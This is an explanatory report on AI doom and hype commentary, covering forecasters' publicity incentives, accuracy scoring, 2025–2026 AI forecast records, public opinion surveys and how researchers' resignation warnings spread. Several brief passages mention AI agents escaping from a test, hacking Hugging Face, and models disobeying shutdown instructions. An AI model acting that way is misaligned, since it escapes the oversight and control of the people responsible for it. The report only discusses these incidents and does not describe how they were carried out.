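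Forecasters' distance from the average forecast varied by employer in the order the model predicts. Economists at industrial companies such as Ford and DuPont, which use forecasts mainly for planning, differed from the average by 0.37 percentage points on average. Independent forecasters, who have to attract their own clients, differed by 0.82 points. Banks stayed close to the average, and securities firms strayed further from it.

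Straying from the average didn't make the forecasts more accurate. Over the whole period, the average forecast beat all but one of the 38 firms with long enough records to compare. Four firms beat it between 1977 and 1986 and ten between 1987 and 1995, but none did in both periods. The independents had the largest errors.

The type of employer explained only about 10% of the variation in how far forecasters strayed. Unusual people may also choose to work for themselves, and some of them may have been sincerely overconfident. The evidence fits the publicity model, but it can't show what any forecaster privately believed.

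In five of the six groups, forecasts above and below the average nearly cancelled out. So seeking publicity seems to have pushed forecasters apart without making them more pessimistic or optimistic overall. If AI commentators respond the same way, we should expect more extreme warnings and promises, with fewer people in between. Readers who want their beliefs confirmed could also slant the commentary in one direction.

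### What exaggeration costs in accuracy

Brier scores, which rise with the squared gap between forecast and outcome, also show how much accuracy a forecaster gives up by exaggerating. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but publicly says q, the score they should expect is:

p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The term p(1 − p) comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, so no forecaster can avoid it. The term (q − p)² is the penalty for reporting a probability q that differs from the probability p the forecaster believes.

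Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will eliminate a certain job by 2030 can expect a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09 if they say so. If they say 50%, they can expect 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.25. The exaggeration adds 0.4² = 0.16, nearly tripling the score.

Because the formula squares the gap, small exaggerations barely worsen a forecaster's score. Saying 20% instead of 10% adds 0.01 to the expected score, a difference nobody would notice without checking hundreds of forecasts. A large exaggeration can also look brilliant. In the one case in ten where the job does disappear, the person who said 50% gets a better score (0.25) than the one who honestly said 10% (0.81). If journalists then look for someone who predicted it, they will call the exaggerator.

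### Competing to sound certain

Clients often choose an adviser before they can tell whether the advice is any good. *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (Radzevick and Moore, 2011) reports three experiments in which people sold advice. Advisers overstated their confidence, which helped them sell. Competition made the overconfidence worse, even when some advisers were better than others.

Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise* reprints a 2009 New Scientist account of an experiment in which volunteers earned cash by guessing people's weights from photographs. In each of eight rounds, they bought advice from one of four other volunteers. They could see how confident each adviser was, but not which weights the adviser had chosen. More confident advisers found more buyers, so the advisers' answers became more precise as the game went on. This trend disappeared when buyers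 could only take or leave the advice of a single adviser.

In the later rounds, buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but this effect was weaker than their preference for confident advisers. A consultant with one long-term client is therefore under less pressure to sound certain than a YouTuber whose viewers can see a dozen rival videos beside the one they are watching.

Buyers had some reason to look for confidence. *Confident judgments of (mis)information veracity are more, rather than less, accurate* (Banerjee, Rocklage and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 503 people who judged whether news headlines were accurate. People who were confident about a specific headline were more often right, but those who were confident in their abilities in general were more often wrong. A commentator whose confidence varies from claim to claim may therefore deserve more attention than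 one who is sure about everything.

Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, found that honest forecasters do not have to hide their doubts, although the weight-guessing experiments might suggest they do. In 11 studies, 4,806 participants received advice about uncertain events. They preferred confident advisers to those who said they were "not sure", but did not mark advisers down for giving a range, giving a numerical probability or calling one outcome more likely than another. When participants chose between two advisers, most picked the one whose advice included uncertainty, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*. They did dislike it when a confident adviser added "probably".

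In a follow-up, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) gave some participants an adviser's forecast with a confidence interval, a range that the true figure should fall within. In all but one of the studies, these participants were at least slightly more likely than the others to choose the adviser's forecast over their own.

Rude (2023) suggests that the two sets of results might differ because they involve different kinds of uncertainty. A person in a photograph has a definite weight, so a vague estimate may look like a lack of skill, but nobody can know the result of a future event, so a range may look like good judgement. Forecasts about AI are closer to the second case, so forecasters may not lose credibility by saying "30%, give or take 15" instead of "definitely".

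However, these participants had already agreed to read the advice. A creator first has to get people to click, and a title has little room for a range. The creator can state a view plainly in the title and give the probability in the first minute, which at least tells everyone who clicked how sure the creator is.

### Famous experts

*Expert Predictions Often Aren't*, in Reason, reports that the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 284 experts to predict events over about 20 years. They made 82,361 forecasts, according to the Journal of Accountancy, which also reports that the experts the media sought out did even worse than their colleagues. Menand's *Everybody's an Expert* quotes Tetlock as saying that the famous experts were more overconfident than colleagues who "eked out existences far from the limelight".

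Gardner's *Clear confident and wrong* attributes this to the style of thinking that the media and the public prefer. Experts who had one big idea and reached clear, confident conclusions did worst. Those who drew on many sources and admitted mistakes did better, whether they were left-wing or right-wing, optimists or pessimists. On this account, producers looked for confident people, who were more often wrong to begin with. But success could also make an expert overconfident, and a correlation between fame and overconfidence can't distinguish between these explanations.

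Writers who want to dismiss experts often overstate Tetlock's findings. Bet On It's *Tackling Tetlock* points out that Tetlock left out questions specialists would have found dumb. His results therefore show overconfidence on controversial questions, not on matters where a field has a solid consensus. In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins adds that other people did worse than the experts, and simple algorithms did better than both.

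The future of AI is very controversial, so Tetlock's warning probably applies to it. The warning gives listeners a reason to doubt a famous AI commentator's confidence, but no way to know whether the commentator expects too much or too little of AI.

### How forecasts about AI have turned out

Most forecasters have underestimated AI progress since early 2025. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised in six months took six to 18 months to arrive.

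| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a person takes | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
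| AI solves a famous open maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving such a maths problem by the end of 2027, a forecast with a Brier score of 0.86 (lower is better). A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted it, in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

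Bold claims about what AI would be able to do were often closer to the truth than cautious ones. A claim can go beyond the evidence available at the time and still come true, so people who called such claims hype were sometimes being reasonable, even though they were often wrong about what would happen next.

The publicity model doesn't explain this error. Under that model, forecasters know the true odds, so their average forecast should be about right, but here it was too low. Superforecasters earned their name through accuracy rather than fame, and they still did badly, so rewarding accuracy doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts when the subject is new. Todd attributes the error partly to the habit of expecting a return to the slower trend from before 2024.

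The record is also less impressive than a list of separate misses would suggest, because the misses share a cause. Anyone who expected fast progress would have done well on most of the questions, and badly on most of them if progress had slowed. None of the firms in the Blue Chip survey that beat the average in one decade did so again in the next, and 18 months is a much shorter test. Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss and had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, although his own forecasts came out as too slow.

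Some bold forecasts went too far. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own organisation's scenario and found that progress on its numerical measures was about 65% as fast as predicted. A July update raised the estimate to about 75%. At those rates, a step predicted to take a year would take 16 to 18 months.

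Critics of AI have made bold predictions too. In November 2024 the writer Ed Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company". Luu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* reports that Meta's revenue grew by 22% in 2025, and by 30% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier. Luu thinks people cite Zitron as someone who has looked at the numbers, and that Zitron's anger also increases engagement. Because the prediction had no date, Zitron could still say that Meta is dying.

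*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website by AI Forecast Ledger, shows a much worse record for bold claims. AI Forecast Ledger logs what it considers the loudest predictions about AI, and only one of the five it had settled by September 2026 was correct. The misses included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

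The website's findings and Todd's conflict less than they appear to. A prediction that comes true a year late counts as a miss on the website but as only a small error in Todd's assessment. The claims on the website were also chosen for being loud, so they are probably more extreme than average. Five cases are also very few, since a forecaster who is right half the time would get at most one out of five right about 19% of the time.

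### Why nobody can score claims about extinction

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, ranging from about zero, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to credit Yampolskiy's forecast. Until then, LeCun's forecast will look more accurate, even if the danger is great.

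Waiting does little to show which extinction forecast is right. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction by 2100 a 50% chance and another gives it 1%, with the risk spread evenly over the years in both forecasts, and a listener thinks each forecaster is equally likely to be right. After ten years without a disaster, the listener should still give the alarmed forecaster a 48% chance of being right. If the danger begins only once AI surpasses people, safe years before then are no evidence for either forecast.

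Todd's results do bear on the part of the argument about how soon powerful AI will arrive. Someone might think there is a 50% chance of AI far beyond human ability by 2035, and a 20% chance that it would kill everyone if it arrived. That makes the risk 10%. If fast progress convinces them that such AI is 90% likely by then, the risk rises to 18%. For someone who agrees about the timing but thinks the chance of it killing everyone is 1%, the risk would rise from 0.5% to 0.9%. Their estimates would still differ by a factor of 20, because progress in mathematics doesn't show what a superhuman AI would do.

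The 111 AI experts in Field's survey disagreed about both how soon advanced AI will arrive and how it will behave. About 42% agreed that AI better than the best human scientists is too far away to be worth worrying about, and the forecasting record since then gives them a reason to reconsider. But 37% agreed that future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own, and 35% that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Benchmark scores don't settle either of these claims. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, so the percentages may not represent the profession.

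A forecaster's good record on AI's abilities might still show sound judgement in general. According to CXO Advisory's summary of Tetlock's book, people who did well on short-term forecasts also did well on long-term ones and on subjects outside their expertise. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, is more doubtful. In Daniel Kokotajlo's earlier forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, the technical predictions held up but most of the political and cultural ones didn't. Tetlock's evidence covers far more people, but none of his questions was about extinction. A good record justifies listening carefully to someone's argument about extinction, but the argument still has to be judged on its merits.

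### Ways to reward accuracy

Forecasting tournaments pay people for being right. Suppose a tournament pays $1,000 × (1 − Brier score) for each question. Someone who thinks an event has a 10% chance of happening expects to earn $910 by answering 10% and $750 by answering 50%, so they expect to earn $160 more by being honest. A speaking fee could easily exceed that. The same person could also enter 10% in the tournament and say 50% on a podcast, so a tournament improves public debate only if it scores public statements.

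The way a tournament awards prizes also affects forecasts. LeCompte summarises a 2007 paper by Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler, who showed that forecasters competing against each other do best by stating extreme probabilities. Suppose ten people believe an event has a 10% chance, and only the best score wins. If the others say 10%, someone who says 9% will beat them nine times out of ten. A rival can then say 8%, and so on down towards zero, while another can say 100% and hope to win the one time in ten that the event happens. Paying everyone according to their own score avoids this problem but makes the contest less exciting.

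Prediction markets let people bet money on their forecasts. A typical contract pays $1 if something happens, such as an AI system passing a named test by the end of 2027. If it costs 30 cents, a commentator who believes the chance is 50% expects to make 20 cents on each contract. One who says 50% but believes 10% expects to lose 20 cents. Buying is therefore fairly good evidence of belief, but refusing to buy doesn't prove that a commentator is insincere, since many people dislike gambling.

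A prediction market on human extinction would not work, because nobody could collect the winnings. Even Yampolskiy would have no financial reason to buy a contract that pays out when everyone is dead, so its price would stay close to zero however great the danger was.

AI may make forecasts easier to check. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on standard questions. Once again, this happened sooner than expected. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that the median superforecaster had expected AI to pass the superforecasters' benchmark score by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033.

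Alexander notes that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, and that prediction markets cover only a small selection of questions. An editor could now get an AI estimate for almost any dated claim and print it beside the commentator's. These estimates would help less with warnings about extinction, which depend on conditional questions such as what a superhuman AI would do if someone built it. Researchers don't yet know how well AI forecasters handle such questions.

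The most practical way to test warnings and promises about the distant future is to ask for nearer-term predictions that follow from the same theory. Lifland and Kokotajlo could grade *AI 2027* because it contained numbers and dates. Someone who expects AI to escape human control could say how often models will disobey shutdown instructions in independent tests next year. Someone who expects it to cure most diseases could say how many AI-designed drugs will pass large clinical trials by 2030. Both should also say beforehand which results would make them less confident, because otherwise they can explain away any result.

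### Do audiences use track records?

A public record of past forecasts changes what commentators earn only if audiences care about it. They should be most likely to care in sport, where fans learn within days whether a prediction was right. *Pundits* (Smith and Wooten, 2013) examines how accuracy and confidence relate to sports pundits' popularity, based on their Twitter followers. According to Religion News Service, perfect accuracy was associated with 3.5% more popularity, and constant confidence with 17% more. Confident pundits may also be funnier or better known, which could explain some of their popularity.

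Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) ran a cleaner test in *Cheap talk and credibility*. In their second experiment, 377 people guessed weights from five photographs with an adviser's help. The researchers varied the adviser's confidence (about 95% or about 30%) and accuracy (always right or always wrong). Some participants learned after each photograph how accurate the adviser had been, some were never told, and some could give up a lottery ticket to find out.

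When the information was free, people followed accurate advisers more than inaccurate ones and gave the lowest ratings to confident advisers who were wrong. When there was no information, people moved 93% of the way from their own guess to the adviser's if the adviser was confident, and 60% if the adviser was unconfident.

When the information cost a ticket, only 44% of people ever bought it. People were less likely to check a confident adviser (35%) than an unconfident one (53%), although confidence was unrelated to accuracy in the experiment. Confidence therefore helped advisers who were wrong, both by making them more persuasive and by making people less likely to find them out.

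Looking up an AI commentator's old predictions takes a lot of effort, so a website of track records will probably reach few of the people who need it. The records would be more useful on screen beside the speaker's name, where viewers could see them without searching. Commentators with poor records have little reason to display them, so a podcast host or platform would have to do it for every guest, including those who bring in the most views.

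## What audiences come to believe and whom they trust

Doom and hype content could affect how worried people are about AI, how accurate their beliefs are, and whom they trust. These effects are easy to confuse, but people can worry about AI and still underestimate its progress. In 2025, 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI and only 10% were more excited than concerned, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026). Yet in Todd's review of forecasts, the general public was among the groups that most underestimated AI's progress.

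### How worried Americans are

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys of US adults. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five, but the wording made a large difference. When Pew offered "equally concerned and excited" as an answer in June 2026, 37% chose it, while 52% were more concerned and 9% more excited. When Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more harm or more good, 55% chose harm and 34% chose good.

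Roser left out opt-in polls, which anyone can sign up to answer. One such poll suggested that a fifth of US adults under 30 considered the Holocaust a myth, but the figure was only 3% when Pew put the question to a randomly recruited panel.

In September, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Quinnipiac didn't ask how likely people thought this was, and someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could reasonably be very concerned. Roser nevertheless takes the result to mean that 73% believe there is such a risk. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

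### Do extinction stories distract people?

Some critics argue that talk of extinction distracts from harm that AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the US and the UK. Outside a control group that read nothing, each participant read five headlines, with a few lines of text under each, about one of three topics: AI as a threat to humanity, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the writing style would be the same across topics.

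The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The average would rise that much if about one reader in four moved up one point.

Extinction headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, they lowered people's ratings of how much those harms would matter by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the large number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, the ratings rose by 0.11 points, which was not statistically significant. Participants still thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

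The experiments are good evidence against the distraction argument for ordinary readers, because they assigned headlines at random. But they measured opinions after a single sitting, while a regular viewer of an alarming channel may see hundreds of such headlines. Extinction stories could also distract politicians and editors, who have to choose which problems to spend time on, even if they don't distract the public.

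### Which warnings make people want to act

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to do something about AI, such as sign a petition. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages chosen at random, and so saw each of the 18 messages about three times.

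Messages about jobs and children did best. Messages about existential risk had the lowest average score and ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, although they ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

A ranking like this can't show that extinction warnings fail, because one message has to come last even if all 18 would persuade people to sign. It also measures what people think would move them to act, rather than what they believe or do. Three messages are few to represent a theme, and one about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real pulled down the average for mental health.

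Trippenbach and colleagues work in advocacy, and the result suits their argument that campaigners should start with everyday harms. But they also believe the extinction risk is real, so they had no obvious motive to discredit warnings about it. If they are right, a funder who measures success by emails to politicians would get more from videos about jobs than about extinction, even if the extinction videos drew more views.

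### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He then spoke for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised counterarguments, before taking questions from the audience. Attendees estimated, before and after the event, the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) matched the before and after answers of 89 of the roughly 180 people who came.

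The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, which makes the shift look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the middle of its range, so the median had to jump straight from 50% to 70%. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Average change |
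|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their views the most, perhaps because they were hearing good arguments for the first time, or because they knew too little to resist a practised speaker. The fall among experts came from just two people.

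The study had no control group, and people who choose to spend an evening on a book with that title are unusual. Their median estimate before the talk was already ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. Some may have raised their answers because they had just heard the speaker argue for a high number. Soares also had a stake in the result, because he gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study. A much more informative study would have randomly assigned half of the audience to hear a sceptic instead and asked everyone again three months later.

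Newcomers' confidence in their estimates rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale after about an hour. The survey cannot show whether their estimates became more accurate.

### How accurate people's beliefs are

Researchers often judge the public's beliefs about risk by comparing them with experts'. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), for example, calls for better communication to bring public perceptions closer to expert evaluations. The comparison makes sense when experts know the answer, but Field found that they disagree widely about extinction risk, so an audience that differs from the median expert isn't necessarily wrong.

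The accuracy of people's beliefs about AI is easier to measure on questions with known answers. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 US adults in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*. About 66% agreed that AI may give a wrong answer to a factual question. But 18% believed that AI will always tell the truth if the prompt is well written, and another 31% neither agreed nor disagreed.

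Questions like these could help compare the audiences of alarmed, enthusiastic and neutral channels. Hype and doom content might each lead people to overrate what chatbots can do today, because both present AI as powerful.

### Trust in AI scientists

*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) used a nationally representative panel to compare what Americans think of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. About 1,500 to 1,700 people answered each survey. The table shows some of the average ratings on a scale from 1 (least favourable) to 5 (most favourable).

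| Quality | AI scientists (2025) | Scientists in general (2025) | Climate scientists (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Don't cut corners | 2.80 | 2.91 | 3.12 |
| Don't cause unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |

AI scientists got their lowest rating on unintended consequences, which Walter and colleagues count as part of prudence. People considered them fairly competent and not much more likely than other scientists to cut corners. The ratings barely changed between 2024 and 2025, although more people started using AI.

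A low rating of AI scientists for unintended consequences may be justified, since many AI scientists would agree with it. Anyone who believes a scientist's warning that AI could escape human control also has to believe that AI research may have terrible unintended consequences. Warnings that convince people could therefore lower their rating of AI scientists.

### Trust in companies and the press

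Americans trust AI companies even less. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 45% had no trust at all in the companies' leaders, 29% did not have much, and only 3% had a lot. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that 27% trust businesses to use AI responsibly.

The press isn't in a strong position to correct the companies. Radcliffe and Burton (2026), in *Maybe America's trust problem isn't as dire as it looks*, report a survey from the summer of 2026 in which 27% of people had a great deal or quite a bit of trust in information from public television and radio. The figure was 22% for both local and national television news, and lower for other sources. The survey asked about news in general, so trust in AI coverage may be higher or lower.

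The 24% who trust AI companies' leaders include 21% who have only "some" trust, while the figures for the press leave out people who gave that answer. The figures therefore don't show that the public trusts these leaders about as much as television news.

Low trust in AI companies may also make their warnings less persuasive. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which people turned a dial to show how they felt about a message as they heard it. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. The August script instead described how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, and people found it far more persuasive.

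The groups were small, there was no control group, and Engagious had also changed other parts of the script. But participants disbelieved many of the optimistic script's promises about health, food and the economy, so they weren't simply accepting whatever they heard.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Gaertig and Simmons found that people don't rate advisers lower for giving a range. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the same holds for published figures. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a statistic, such as the number of unemployed people in the UK. Some saw only the figure of 1,484,000. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a statement that the figure was somewhat uncertain and could be higher or lower.

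Van der Bles and colleagues combined four experiments and found that giving a range with a number lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, a small effect, and had no significant effect on trust in the source. A vague statement of uncertainty lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in the source by 0.21. The researchers also tested ranges on the BBC News website, where some readers were told that unemployment was "between 3.7% and 4.1%". Among the 1,531 readers who answered questions afterwards, those who saw the range trusted the figure and the statisticians about as much as those who did not.

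These statistics all described the present or the past, but most arguments about AI concern the future. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a study that tested a forecast with 2,309 people in the UK during the Covid pandemic. Some read a forecast of about 591 deaths a day in the coming week. Adding a very wide range, from 371 to 1,081, made no significant difference to trust in the number or in the people who produced it. A vague statement of uncertainty again lowered trust in the number.

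Kerr and colleagues cite another Covid study with a different result, in which giving a range reduced trust in scientists. Nobody seems to have repeated these experiments with claims about AI. Audiences may see a range for next week's deaths as a sign of competence but a range of 5% to 60% for human extinction as a guess.

### Why media use and worry can go together

A survey might find that people who follow AI news worry more about AI than people who don't. The news could have worried them, but worried people could also look for more news, or something else could cause both.

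An example with invented numbers shows how a third factor can produce the whole difference. Of 1,000 people, 200 have jobs that AI could soon do. In this group, 80% are worried about AI and 70% follow news about it. Among the other 800, 30% are worried and 20% follow the news. Within each group, those who follow the news are no more worried than those who don't. Yet across all 1,000 people, 53% of those who follow the news are worried, compared with 34% of those who don't. A researcher who didn't ask about jobs might blame the news for the 19-point gap.

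Surveys don't show a consistent link in the expected direction. In 2025, Walter and colleagues found that people who used more centrist news and more social media had slightly better opinions of AI scientists. Media habits and political ideology together explained 49% of the variation in opinions of climate scientists but only 7% for AI scientists. Eom and colleagues found more support for AI research among people who paid attention to news about the politics and ethics of new technology. They write that attention "increased" support, but a single survey can't show that attention was the cause.

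In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 49% thought AI would be very or extremely risky for society, but only 24% thought it would be for themselves. This gap hints at the influence of alarming media coverage, because people know their own lives at first hand but learn about the rest of society largely from the media. The gap could also come from the common tendency to think that bad things happen to other people.

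### Other reasons to worry

Many people have reasons to worry about AI that don't depend on doom content. Nearly eight in ten Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade, according to Semafor. Someone whose employer has replaced colleagues with software can worry about AI without having watched a video about it. Families near a new data centre may blame AI for a higher electricity bill.

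Real incidents also affect public interest in AI. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero after hundreds of experts and executives signed a statement about extinction in 2023, but rose in August 2025 after reports about a teenager's suicide that involved a chatbot. Most people hear about incidents through the media, so an incident and its coverage are not separate causes. It is harder to tell whether coverage makes people more worried than the incident justifies.

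In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. Press attention to AI rose sharply after ChatGPT's launch, but millions of people also tried the product themselves, so the trend doesn't settle whether coverage changed public opinion.

Concern then barely changed, from 50% in 2025 to 52% in 2026, while the negative share of articles in Carma's international samples more than doubled. Answers to Quinnipiac's question about harm and good also changed little between March and September 2026, despite the news about rogue agents. If negative coverage quickly made people more worried, we would expect larger changes.

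But these questions are crude, since someone who goes from uneasy to terrified may give the same answer both times. Other surveys did record a change. The share of people who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40% in a year, and the shift was especially large among young adults (Gallup, 2026).

### The missing experiment

No known experiment has directly tested whether one revenue model leaves a publisher's audience with worse-calibrated beliefs about AI than another. Hoes and Gilardi varied the headlines people read, and *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) varied whether briefing material described AI in human terms. The coins-in-a-jar experiment varied how advisers earned money and measured the accuracy of the people they advised, but it didn't involve publishers or AI.

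A direct test could have 30 writers each produce a weekly newsletter about AI for six months. The researchers would pay ten by the click, ten by the number of subscribers who renew, and ten a fixed salary, assigning both writers and readers to these groups at random. Every reader would then give probabilities for the same 40 dated questions about AI, and the researchers would compare the groups' Brier scores once the answers were known.

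If readers' scores typically varied by 0.08, a study would need about 1,000 readers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.01 between two groups. Differences between individual writers would raise that number, and with only one writer per group, any difference in scores might only reflect the writers' skill.

Luck would affect the results even with many readers because, as in Todd's review, one unusually fast or slow period for AI would determine many of the answers at once. The researchers would therefore need to repeat the experiment over several periods and include questions about harm as well as progress.

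## How expert warnings are received

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon's announcement that he had resigned from Anthropic drew more than 100 million views within days. Similar warnings from several better-known researchers since 2023 had reached far fewer people. How far a warning spreads can depend on much more than its content, and people who see it may not believe it.

### Three resignations

Jan Leike, who co-led a safety team at OpenAI, left in May 2024. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026. Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 and explained why in seven posts on X. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares how many views each announcement received, and *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) gives a later figure for Coxon.

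| Researcher | Words from the warning | Views |
|---|---|---|
| Leike, May 2024 | "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million |
| Sharma, February 2026 | "the world is in peril" | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Coxon, September 2026 | "gambling with our lives" | Over 100 million within days, 169 million by 13 September |

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped make modern AI possible, had left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the danger. He put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% to 20%. People referred to his warning for years, but it drew a much smaller reaction than Coxon's.

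Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that 100 million people saw Coxon's posts, which is probably too high. X counts a view each time it shows someone a post, so one person can account for several views. Even so, the gap between Coxon and the others is far too large for counting methods to explain.

### Why Coxon's warning spread

Some of Coxon's colleagues backed him almost at once. He posted in the evening, Pacific time, and by the next morning in Europe, Stanciuc (2026) had reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger had called him correct and said that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's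 account "broadly accurate". Even Dario Amodei, who runs the company, said "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", according to paddo.

These replies made the warning more credible because they came from people who knew the company and still worked there. But they can't fully explain its reach. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signers included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, so the letter had much more support from insiders than Coxon did. Yet by Lichtenberg's account, politicians responded to Coxon faster and from more sides.

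The July incident is a weak explanation for the same reason, since the letter came soon after it and should have benefited more than Coxon's warning did. The incident and later events may still have prepared people for his warning. For example, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, which it had rated "critical" for hacking, five days before he resigned.

Lichtenberg also points to anger about data centres. Polls had shown an even three-way split until February and March 2026, when a majority turned against them. By September, 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity rates. In two other polls, at least 71% opposed a data centre in their own area. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved over the summer to pause or restrict construction.

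This anger helps explain why politicians were ready to listen to Coxon, but it explains the view counts less well. Alarming posts about AI were already widely read in February 2026, before most of the public had turned against data centres. Matt Shumer's essay drew tens of millions of views that month, and Sharma's post drew about 1 million.

Chance could account for much of the difference. Posts spread when people who see them pass them on, so a small change in sharing can have a very large effect on reach. If a post starts with 100,000 views and every 100 views lead to 90 more, which lead to another 81, and so on, the total is 100,000 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 1 million. If sharing is 11% higher, so that every 100 views lead to 99.9 more, the total is 100,000 ÷ (1 − 0.999) = 100 million, a hundred times as many.

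Better wording, an angrier public or an early share by a famous account could each explain that difference. Three posts are too few to separate these causes. X's records of who shared each post, and when, would at least show whether a few large accounts were responsible.

### Availability cascades

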